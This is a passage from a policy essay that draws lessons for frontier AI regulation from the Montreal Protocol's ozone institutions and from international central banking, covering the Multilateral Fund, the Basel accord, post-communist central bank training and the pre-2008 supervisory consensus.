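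Competition between companies helped to correct the advice. Chemical makers said that CFC-113, which electronics factories used for cleaning, would be especially hard to replace, and electronics companies agreed at first. But in 1988 AT&T and Petroferm announced a natural alternative, and other companies found ways to avoid cleaning circuit boards altogether. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, while the chemical industry was still looking for a replacement.

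Something similar happened with refrigerators. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer. Germany's main manufacturers at first opposed the idea but later adopted it. By 1996 the technology had 90% of the German household refrigerator market. It made no impact in North America, partly because of safety rules.

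These cases support the economists' argument for consulting advisers with opposing interests. A government that had asked only the chemical makers would have been too pessimistic about replacing CFC-113. Customers were a good second source because they knew the technology and didn't depend on selling the old product.

### Ozone units and officers' networks

Developing countries were using less than a fifth of the world's CFCs and did not want to pay for a problem they had hardly caused. In 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of complying with the treaty. *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (Kelly 2004), a case study by the World Bank's evaluation department, describes how the fund works. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee, and the World Bank, three UN agencies and some donor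 governments carry out the projects. The treaty also provides for trade sanctions, which give countries another reason to take part.

The Multilateral Fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries by June 2026 and completed 86% of them, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. Some of the Fund's money goes to national ozone units, the government offices that manage the treaty's work in each country. Many countries also use import licences and quotas.

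Suppose an importer in a small country wants to bring in 200 cylinders of refrigerant. An ozone officer checks whether the treaty controls that chemical and whether any of the year's quota is left, then tells customs whether to let the shipment in. The officer has to recognise chemicals, read shipping documents and spot false labels, but doesn't need to understand atmospheric science. The panels study the science for every country, and governments turn the findings into a list of chemicals with deadlines. This division of work is probably the main reason a country with no atmospheric scientists can take part.

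Officers also learn from one another. The Fund and the Swedish government pay for regional networks, run by UNEP, that link ozone units in more than 114 developing countries. At one meeting of the Asia-Pacific networks, reported by Refindustry, a UNEP coordinator went through the countries' compliance with the treaty. The officers then reviewed the help planned for 2022 and agreed to look for more ways to help each other.

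At such meetings, an officer who has caught smugglers on a small budget can give a neighbouring country better advice than most visiting professors could. Officers can also learn which countries are falling behind, and few will want theirs to be one of them. UNEP says the networks have improved compliance, but it manages them and so has an interest in reporting success.

The Fund planned its own evaluation of the networks for 2022. Regions joined at different times (Europe and Central Asia only around 2003), so evaluators could compare how quickly countries reported their data or detected illegal imports before and after joining, with regions that had not yet joined as a control.

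### What the evaluations found

The most positive assessment comes from MOPAN, a group of 19 donor countries that examines the international organisations they fund. Its *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020) reports that developing countries had met, or were on track to meet, the vast majority of their targets. It calls the Fund's partnerships with ozone units key to the treaty's success. The assessors read 64 documents, interviewed staff at the Fund and its four main agencies, and surveyed partners from 26 countries. Neither the partners nor MOPAN is neutral, since the partners work with the Fund and many of MOPAN's members pay for it.

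MOPAN was more critical of how the Fund learns about its own work. It found that evaluations tended to present results without explaining them, and that the Fund monitored capacity building less well than investment projects. The Fund therefore knew more about converted factories than about what ozone officers had learned. Project proposals also did not explicitly analyse whether the partner had the capacity to continue the work. In 2025, the executive committee approved a policy that separates evaluation from monitoring, according to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025).

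Kelly's study used the same 20 questions as the World Bank's reviews of 25 other global programmes. Her team attended a committee meeting and interviewed delegates, agency officials and World Bank staff. The interviewees knew how the Fund made decisions, but most were not ozone officers. An evaluation that UNEP (2012) presented to the treaty's members included in-depth interviews covering 16 developing countries and nine others, so it also covered only a small share of the countries that receive money.

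Former communist countries that did not qualify for the Fund got help from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), another international fund. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office studied Kazakhstan, Russia, Ukraine and Uzbekistan and found that the help contributed to ending the consumption of about 19,260 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals a year, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. The office compared consumption before and after the help, but industrial output in these countries collapsed after the Soviet Union broke up, which would have reduced consumption anyway. It is therefore unclear how much of the fall was due to the aid.

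*Terminal Evaluation of the UNEP/GEF project “Continued Institutional Strengthening Support for CEITs”* (Smirnov, 2014) assessed a project that was still supporting ozone institutions in the transition countries outside the EU more than 20 years after the Soviet collapse. It found weak institutions and illegal trade in these countries, so even a successful phase-out did not guarantee a capable ozone unit. The evaluation recommended stronger ozone units and customs enforcement.

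The Fund has approved about $350 million for countries that use very little of these chemicals and $3.7 billion for the others. That split makes sense if the aim is to remove the most gas per dollar, but a small country still needs someone to issue licences and inspect cargo, and it may have nobody to take over when that person leaves.

MOPAN's finding of low staff turnover refers to the Fund's own secretariat, so it doesn't settle this concern. The secretariat's stability still helps, because an inexperienced officer can at least call someone there who has done the job for years.

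None of these evaluations compares countries that had ozone units with similar countries that didn't. With projects in 144 countries, there may be hardly any left to compare. The evaluations provide good evidence that developing countries reduced their use of these chemicals while the Fund supported them, but much weaker evidence of how much training or the networks contributed. New equipment, trade sanctions and cheaper substitutes could all have contributed too.

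### How far frontier AI resembles ozone

Scientists can measure ozone and CFCs in the air without relying on government reports. Those measurements showed that someone was still releasing large amounts of CFC-11, a banned chemical. MOPAN called these emissions unexplained. No measurement that any laboratory can check captures the combined effects of all AI models, and even competent institutes can get different scores when testing the same model. An AI regulator therefore depends much more on access to the developer's models and records.

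The CFC and frontier AI industries each have few leading producers. Maxwell and Briscoe count fewer than half a dozen major CFC makers, and DuPont's change of position made stricter rules possible everywhere. One or two frontier AI developers might have a similar effect if they changed their positions. But giving up CFCs would lose DuPont only 2% of its revenue, whereas frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Copying a model that anyone can download is also easier than building a chemical plant.

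AI has no obvious substitute that does the same job without the danger. Narrow systems can replace general ones for some tasks, and developers can add better safeguards, but customers may still prefer the more capable model. Like the companies that gained from strict ozone rules, a developer with unusually good safeguards could profit if regulators required its rivals to match them. OpenAI's request for California to strengthen its AI law may partly reflect this incentive. Regulators can accept such support, but DuPont's defence of HCFCs shows why they should not expect it to extend to every rule.

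Knowledge about ozone-depleting chemicals goes out of date much more slowly than knowledge about AI. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the treaty, and a CFC molecule is the same today as it was in 1974. The list of controlled chemicals has changed, most recently to include hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced some CFCs and HCFCs but warm the climate. Still, an officer trained in 1995 could use most of that knowledge in 2005. A report every four years is far too infrequent for AI, and any list of dangerous models would need updating every few months.

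The payment system may be the easiest part to copy. For national phase-out plans, the Fund pays in instalments, with regular reports and independent verification for each one. Donors who fund AI work usually pay for a course and then end their support. They could instead pay an AI officer's salary for ten years at a small country's financial regulator, on condition that the office collects incident reports from banks and passes urgent warnings on to them. A regional network could connect that officer with colleagues and with a technical institute that can test models.

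Paying for compliance only works if someone can verify that compliance. If an office receives its next instalment for filing twelve incident reports, it will file twelve whether or not anyone has read them. This problem is milder for ozone officials because customs records, factory inspections and air measurements can reveal a false report. For AI, a donor could base part of each year's payment on how the office handles an unannounced mock warning.

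## Historical case: central banking

Bank supervisors have to judge for themselves whether a bank has understated its risks, even though the bank knows its own loans far better than they do. AI regulators are in a similar position with developers, whereas ozone officers can work from a list of chemicals that others have drawn up. Central bankers, who supervise banks in many countries, also belong to a close international profession, which AI regulators lack. During the 1990s they taught their methods to most of the former communist world. But before 2008 most of them shared a belief about banks that proved dangerously wrong.

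### The Basel accord

In 1988, supervisors from twelve rich countries agreed in Basel, Switzerland, that an international bank must have capital equal to at least 8% of its assets, weighted by risk. Capital is mainly the owners' stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The accord weighted loans to a bank's own government at 0%, to home buyers at 50% and to companies at 100%. A bank that had lent $100 million to each group therefore had $150 million of risk-weighted assets and needed $12 million of capital.

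*Between power and purpose* (Kapstein, 1992) is a study of how the supervisors reached this agreement, published in the journal issue that Haas edited on epistemic communities. During the debt crisis of the early 1980s, central bankers all feared that panic at a single international bank could cause a worldwide disaster, but they disagreed about what to do. The economist Herbert Grubel, for example, had proposed an international deposit insurer. Stricter capital rules were another option, but if one country adopted them alone, its banks would lose business to foreign rivals.

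American and British officials ended the stalemate. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, proposed a new capital measure in January 1986, and a year later the two countries' authorities announced a joint plan. Large foreign banks needed to do business in New York and London, so their governments had a strong reason to join a common standard while they could still influence it. Japan, whose banks were expanding fast with little capital, benefited from a concession that let banks count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as capital.

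Kapstein credits the accord to the United States and Britain, which wanted much the same thing and had the power to bring other countries along. He does not argue that central bankers were an epistemic community. They shared a fear and a duty to keep banks sound, but they agreed on a policy aim, one of Haas's four criteria for such a community, only late and under pressure from the two governments. Haas also distinguishes Kapstein's bankers from the true epistemic communities in the journal issue. The interviews Kapstein cites were with officials of the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, so they are probably a better guide to why the United States and Britain wanted the accord than to why Japan accepted it.

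The accord then spread beyond the countries that wrote it. According to Quillin, more than 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s, although it had no enforcement mechanism. International banking standards have reached countries whose small banks do not yet do business abroad. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020), a study of why eleven countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America responded as they did to these standards, found that regulators had strong reputational and competitive reasons to converge on them, whether or not the rules suited local banks. The number of countries that adopt a standard is therefore poor evidence of how many supervisors can judge a bank's risks, and the same would be true of a standard for testing AI models.

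### The Delors Committee

Central bankers also helped to design the euro. In 1988, European leaders meeting in Hanover reaffirmed the goal of economic and monetary union and asked a committee to propose steps towards it. Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, chaired the committee, and most of its members were governors of national central banks. Its 1989 report strongly shaped the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, according to Bruegel (2024), a think tank in Brussels.

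Verdun (1997), in *The role of the Delors Committee in the creation of EMU*, asked whether the committee was an epistemic community, and in a version published in 1999 she concluded that it was. This seems to conflict with Kapstein's view, since both studied central bankers in the late 1980s. The difference may lie in what each group had to agree on. Basel's supervisors had to find a policy, while Europe's leaders had asked the Delors Committee how to build a monetary union, not whether to build one. At least two of the committee's governors, Karl Otto Pöhl of Germany and Robin Leigh-Pemberton of Britain, had a reputation as sceptics of monetary union, but on this narrower question the governors had much in common, including a commitment to stable prices.

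Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist, gives the experts less credit because he thinks the preferences of national policymakers dominated the committee. In 1970, an expert group under Pierre Werner, Luxembourg's prime minister, had also set out a vision of monetary union and a plan for reaching it, but Europe made little progress on that plan in the turbulent 1970s. This supports Moravcsik's view, because a good plan was evidently not enough. Enderlein and Rubio (2014) take a middle view, saying that many factors explain the monetary union and that the committee contributed technical legitimacy and political direction.

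### Teaching central banking after communism

Under communism, central banks mostly kept accounts and supplied cash to governments and state enterprises. After 1989, their staff had to learn to control inflation, run payment systems and regulate new private banks, often while introducing a new currency. In Kyrgyzstan, where the central bank had recently been a branch of the Soviet one, the president chose 31-year-old Ulan Sarbanov as governor.

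*Priests of Prosperity* (Johnson, 2016) gives the fullest account of how these central banks changed. Juliet Johnson, a political scientist at McGill University, conducted more than 160 interviews in 17 countries, mostly between 2000 and 2014, with central bankers, policymakers, commercial bankers and people who provided assistance. The book focuses mainly on Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Russia and Kyrgyzstan.

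Johnson argues that Western central bankers and their allies at the IMF deliberately guided the change, spending millions of dollars on lobbying, training and advice. They were unusually united. They agreed that a central bank should keep prices stable and be independent of politicians, they all had to know English and economics, and they met often. Johnson calls this kind of group a "wormhole network", whose members are close to colleagues far away but cut off from people nearby. A senior Bank of Japan official quoted in *The Culture of Central Banking* felt more comfortable with foreign central bankers than with ordinary Japanese people.

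They taught in several ways. Courses gave newcomers the theory and vocabulary. The Joint Vienna Institute, for example, was set up to train officials from countries leaving central planning. Its *JVI Program 2026* (2026) reports over 56,000 alumni, though many of them never worked at a central bank. Visiting experts helped with particular problems. Coats (2019), who worked at the IMF from 1975 to 2003, lists missions in those years to the central banks of more than twenty countries, including Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Moldova. Resident advisers worked beside the staff for longer, and some staff went abroad to study or to see how an established central bank worked. In Bosnia, an extreme case, the 1995 peace agreement required the first governor of the central bank to be a foreigner, and Peter Nicholl, a New Zealander, did the job for five years.

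In post-communist countries, the laws changed first. By the mid-1990s, every government had passed legislation giving its central bank significant independence, and about a third had granted more independence than Germany, then the model for others. Johnson points out in *Informed Consent or Inappropriate Bondage?* that most passed their first such laws before applying to join the IMF, so loan conditions can't explain the wave. Governments wanted to look like modern sovereign states, and a borrowed law was an easy way to do so. Many restricted their central banks' purchases of new government securities before the governments had issued any.

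The central banks did develop skill, although this case looks like isomorphic mimicry, the copying of an institution's form without its function. In *How Central Banks Changed the World*, Johnson writes that by about 2000 all but the most repressive post-communist countries had reasonably professional and technically proficient central banks. In an earlier paper covering 19 countries, Johnson calls training and technical assistance the most significant cause of this convergence in ideas, techniques and internal organisation, but finds no similar convergence in economic results.

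*It Takes Two to Tango* explains Hungary differently, crediting EU pressure with making its central bank compatible with those of member states in 2001. Both explanations may be partly right, because a condition of membership gives a government a reason to change a law but doesn't give central bankers the skill to forecast inflation. Kyrgyzstan's central bank also changed, though the country had no prospect of joining the EU. Still, Johnson has no good comparison group, because the five main cases are central banks that the Western experts could reach early and regularly. The central banks that lagged were in the most repressive states, which would probably have held them back with or without advisers.

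### Why politicians and commercial banks did not follow

Johnson surveyed staff at three central banks: 86 people in Hungary and 33 in the Czech Republic in 2000, and 66 in Kyrgyzstan in 2001. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they rated these statements:

| Statement (median answer) | Hungary | Czech Republic | Kyrgyzstan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The executive supports the central bank's work | 3 | 3 | 3 |
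| Commercial bankers understand it | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Commercial bankers support it | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The public understands it | 2 | 3 | 3 |

These answers are only central bankers' impressions of other people, but the Hungarian ones suggest that commercial bankers could understand the central bank well and still not support it. They had reason not to, since the central bank was restricting what they did and sometimes wanted to close them down.

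Politicians had mostly granted independence to win approval abroad. They began to regret it when high interest rates got in the way of their spending plans. Central banks were also easy to blame, because the law made them responsible for inflation they often could not control. Financial markets were so small that a change in the central bank's interest rate might have little effect on the rest of the economy.

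By the late 1990s, most of the region's central banks had faced attempts to limit their independence. In 1997, Slovakia's government proposed giving parliament the power to approve the central bank's budget and letting the finance minister recommend half the members of a larger board. The governor argued that this could destabilise the currency, but parliament approved the bill at its first reading on 12 November. The next day, an IMF mission published a report criticising the plan. The governor read from it at length in parliament and warned how rating agencies would react. Two small parties in the coalition then withdrew their support, and the proposal failed.

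The Czech parliament passed a law of this kind in 2000, over the president's veto. The Constitutional Court struck down the part on appointments, and pressure from the EU had undone the rest by May 2002. The Russian government succeeded in reducing its central bank's powers.

In both the Czech and Slovak cases, the experts' economic arguments persuaded few politicians, and it was outside pressure that protected what had been built through outside teaching. Central bankers lost much of that protection once their countries joined the EU in 2004, and they pressed for early adoption of the euro partly to restrain their own governments. Epstein and Johnson (2010) note that many governments in the region resisted the euro even though they had readily accepted central bank independence.

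### The mistake before 2008

The experts taught what they cared about most. Johnson thinks they oversold central bank independence, and that as a result some of their pupils refused to cooperate with finance ministries even when the economy suffered. They also neglected bank supervision. Western central bankers did not agree on how to supervise banks, or even on whether central banks should do it, and their advice was inconsistent and badly coordinated. In Hungary, many households took out loans in Swiss francs before 2008, and their debts grew when the Hungarian currency fell. Better-trained supervisors might have limited this lending, though supervisors in much richer countries also missed large risks.

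One reason they missed them was the belief, which Thiemann, Aldegwy and Ibrocevic (2016) describe as now discredited, that the financial system is sound if and only if each institution in it is sound. But prudent behaviour by each bank can endanger all of them.

Suppose a bank has $100 million of company loans and bonds, and $8 million of capital, exactly the Basel minimum. If these assets lose 2% of their value, the bank has $6 million of capital against $98 million of assets, or about 6%. To get back to 8% without raising new money, it must shrink to $75 million, so it sells $23 million of assets and repays debt. A supervisor who looks only at this bank will approve. But if every bank holds similar assets and sells them in the same month, prices fall again, and all the banks have to sell more.

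In 2000, Andrew Crockett, who ran the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel-based bank for central banks, argued that supervisors should watch the financial system as a whole. Claudio Borio, an economist at the BIS, developed this idea, which is called macroprudential regulation. In 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, told a conference of central bankers that new financial products might have made a severe crisis more likely. Several economists there dismissed the warning.

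In a 2013 study, the political economist Andrew Baker found that after the crash, macroprudential regulation moved from the margins to the centre of the policy agenda in about six months, starting in late 2008. He attributes this partly to its supporters, who were already in the right networks, held respected positions and promoted the idea actively, and partly to events that had made the idea plausible. In *The Bankers’ Paradox*, he calls the change an "insiders' coup d'etat". He also points out that central banks designed the new approach and that it gave them more power. This fits Haas's expectation that a shock makes officials look for a new interpretation, but the officials turned to members of the same profession that had been wrong.

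Scholars disagree about how much changed in practice. ODI's *Book Launch Taming the Cycles of Finance* summarises the range of opinion. Eric Helleiner treats macroprudential regulation as mostly rhetoric, and Geoffrey Underhill argues that the power of the financial industry made it ineffective. Baker sees a real change in thinking that still lacked policy tools. Thiemann and colleagues likewise found that, eight years after the crash, there was no consensus on which measures to use.

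Defenders of the earlier consensus can make a fair case. It mainly promised low inflation, and rich countries got it. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, argued in 2010 that low interest rates had not been the main cause of the American housing bubble, and that stronger regulation and supervision would have been a better remedy than higher rates. Much of the trouble began in companies and investments that bank supervisors did not fully cover, so arguably supervisors had applied the old approach too narrowly. The dissenters' warnings were also hard to use, because a supervisor can know that a credit boom is dangerous without knowing when to stop it, and stopping it too early could cause many people to lose their homes or jobs.

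This is a good defence of stable prices as a goal, but a weaker defence of supervising each bank separately. Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, met its capital requirements in the summer of 2007 but suffered a run that September, after the markets it borrowed from dried up. Checking its capital more thoroughly would not have revealed the danger, which came from everyone else's behaviour.

The consensus on independence also survived some contrary evidence. Central bankers surveyed by the American economist Alan Blinder said the second most important reason to have a reputation for toughness was that it lets them bring down inflation with less harm to the economy. Johnson cites several studies that found no such benefit, or found the opposite. Haas would expect a true epistemic community to give up a causal belief when good evidence contradicts it. Central bankers gave up such a belief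 about bank supervision, but only after a catastrophe.

### What carries over to frontier AI

New central bankers joined an old profession. AI regulators mostly have nothing similar to join.

| | Central bankers | AI regulators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Often their own income, budget and pay scales | Mostly public budgets and civil-service pay |
| Independence | Legal protection; governors often serve six years or more | Often part of a ministry or another executive body |
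| Career | A lifelong profession with colleagues abroad | Often short contracts; the best-paid jobs are at developers |
| Where the expertise is | In other central banks | Largely in the companies they regulate |
| What there is to teach | A widely accepted model | Methods that experts still dispute |

These differences make Johnson's success story hard to repeat. A Kyrgyz official who learned to manage a currency could use the skill for decades at an institution able to pay for it, while the EU AI Office's 2027 recruits will leave after six years at most. A new central bank could also learn from foreign public officials who had no stake in its decisions about local banks, but in 2026 the authorities in the Financial Stability Board had to ask Anthropic for a briefing on its own model.

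The nearest equivalent for AI would be technical institutes teaching regulators. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, could take in a few permanent employees from a foreign regulator for six months, send an evaluator back with them, and invite them to later joint tests. This would combine the methods that central bankers used, and public institutions would still do the teaching. It could begin before AI regulators have their own income or legal independence, though regulators without these may find it hard to keep their trained staff.

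The Slovak and Czech disputes suggest that training only the regulator is risky. A minister who doesn't understand why a model needs testing may cut the testing budget the first time a developer threatens to withhold a product, and few AI regulators could call on an IMF or an EU accession treaty to defend them. Johnson proposed that elected governments set the inflation target and that central banks decide how to reach it and explain their methods in public. A similar division may be useful for AI. A parliament could decide how much risk is acceptable, and the regulator could decide which tests show whether a model exceeds it. Politicians would then have to defend the limit themselves, and might be less inclined to blame the regulator for it.

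The 2008 crisis also shows why dissenters within the profession should be protected. Crockett and Borio worked at the BIS, where they had good salaries and access to every important central banker, so they had already developed an alternative when the crisis discredited the old view. AI evaluators are a small group, many of whom know one another. An expert body that publishes only its "broad consensus", as the UN's AI panel has done, makes it harder for a regulator to find the person who may turn out to be right. The International AI Safety Report sets out the competing views, which is safer even though it gives officials less guidance.

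AI regulators could also repeat the bank supervisors' mistake, because most tests examine one model at a time. A model can pass all of them and still contribute to a disaster in combination with others. If fifty banks use the same model to decide when to sell bonds, they may all sell in the same hour, even though each bank found nothing wrong in its own tests. To anticipate this, a supervisor would have to know which banks use which models, and most of the financial authorities in the Cambridge survey don't collect that data.
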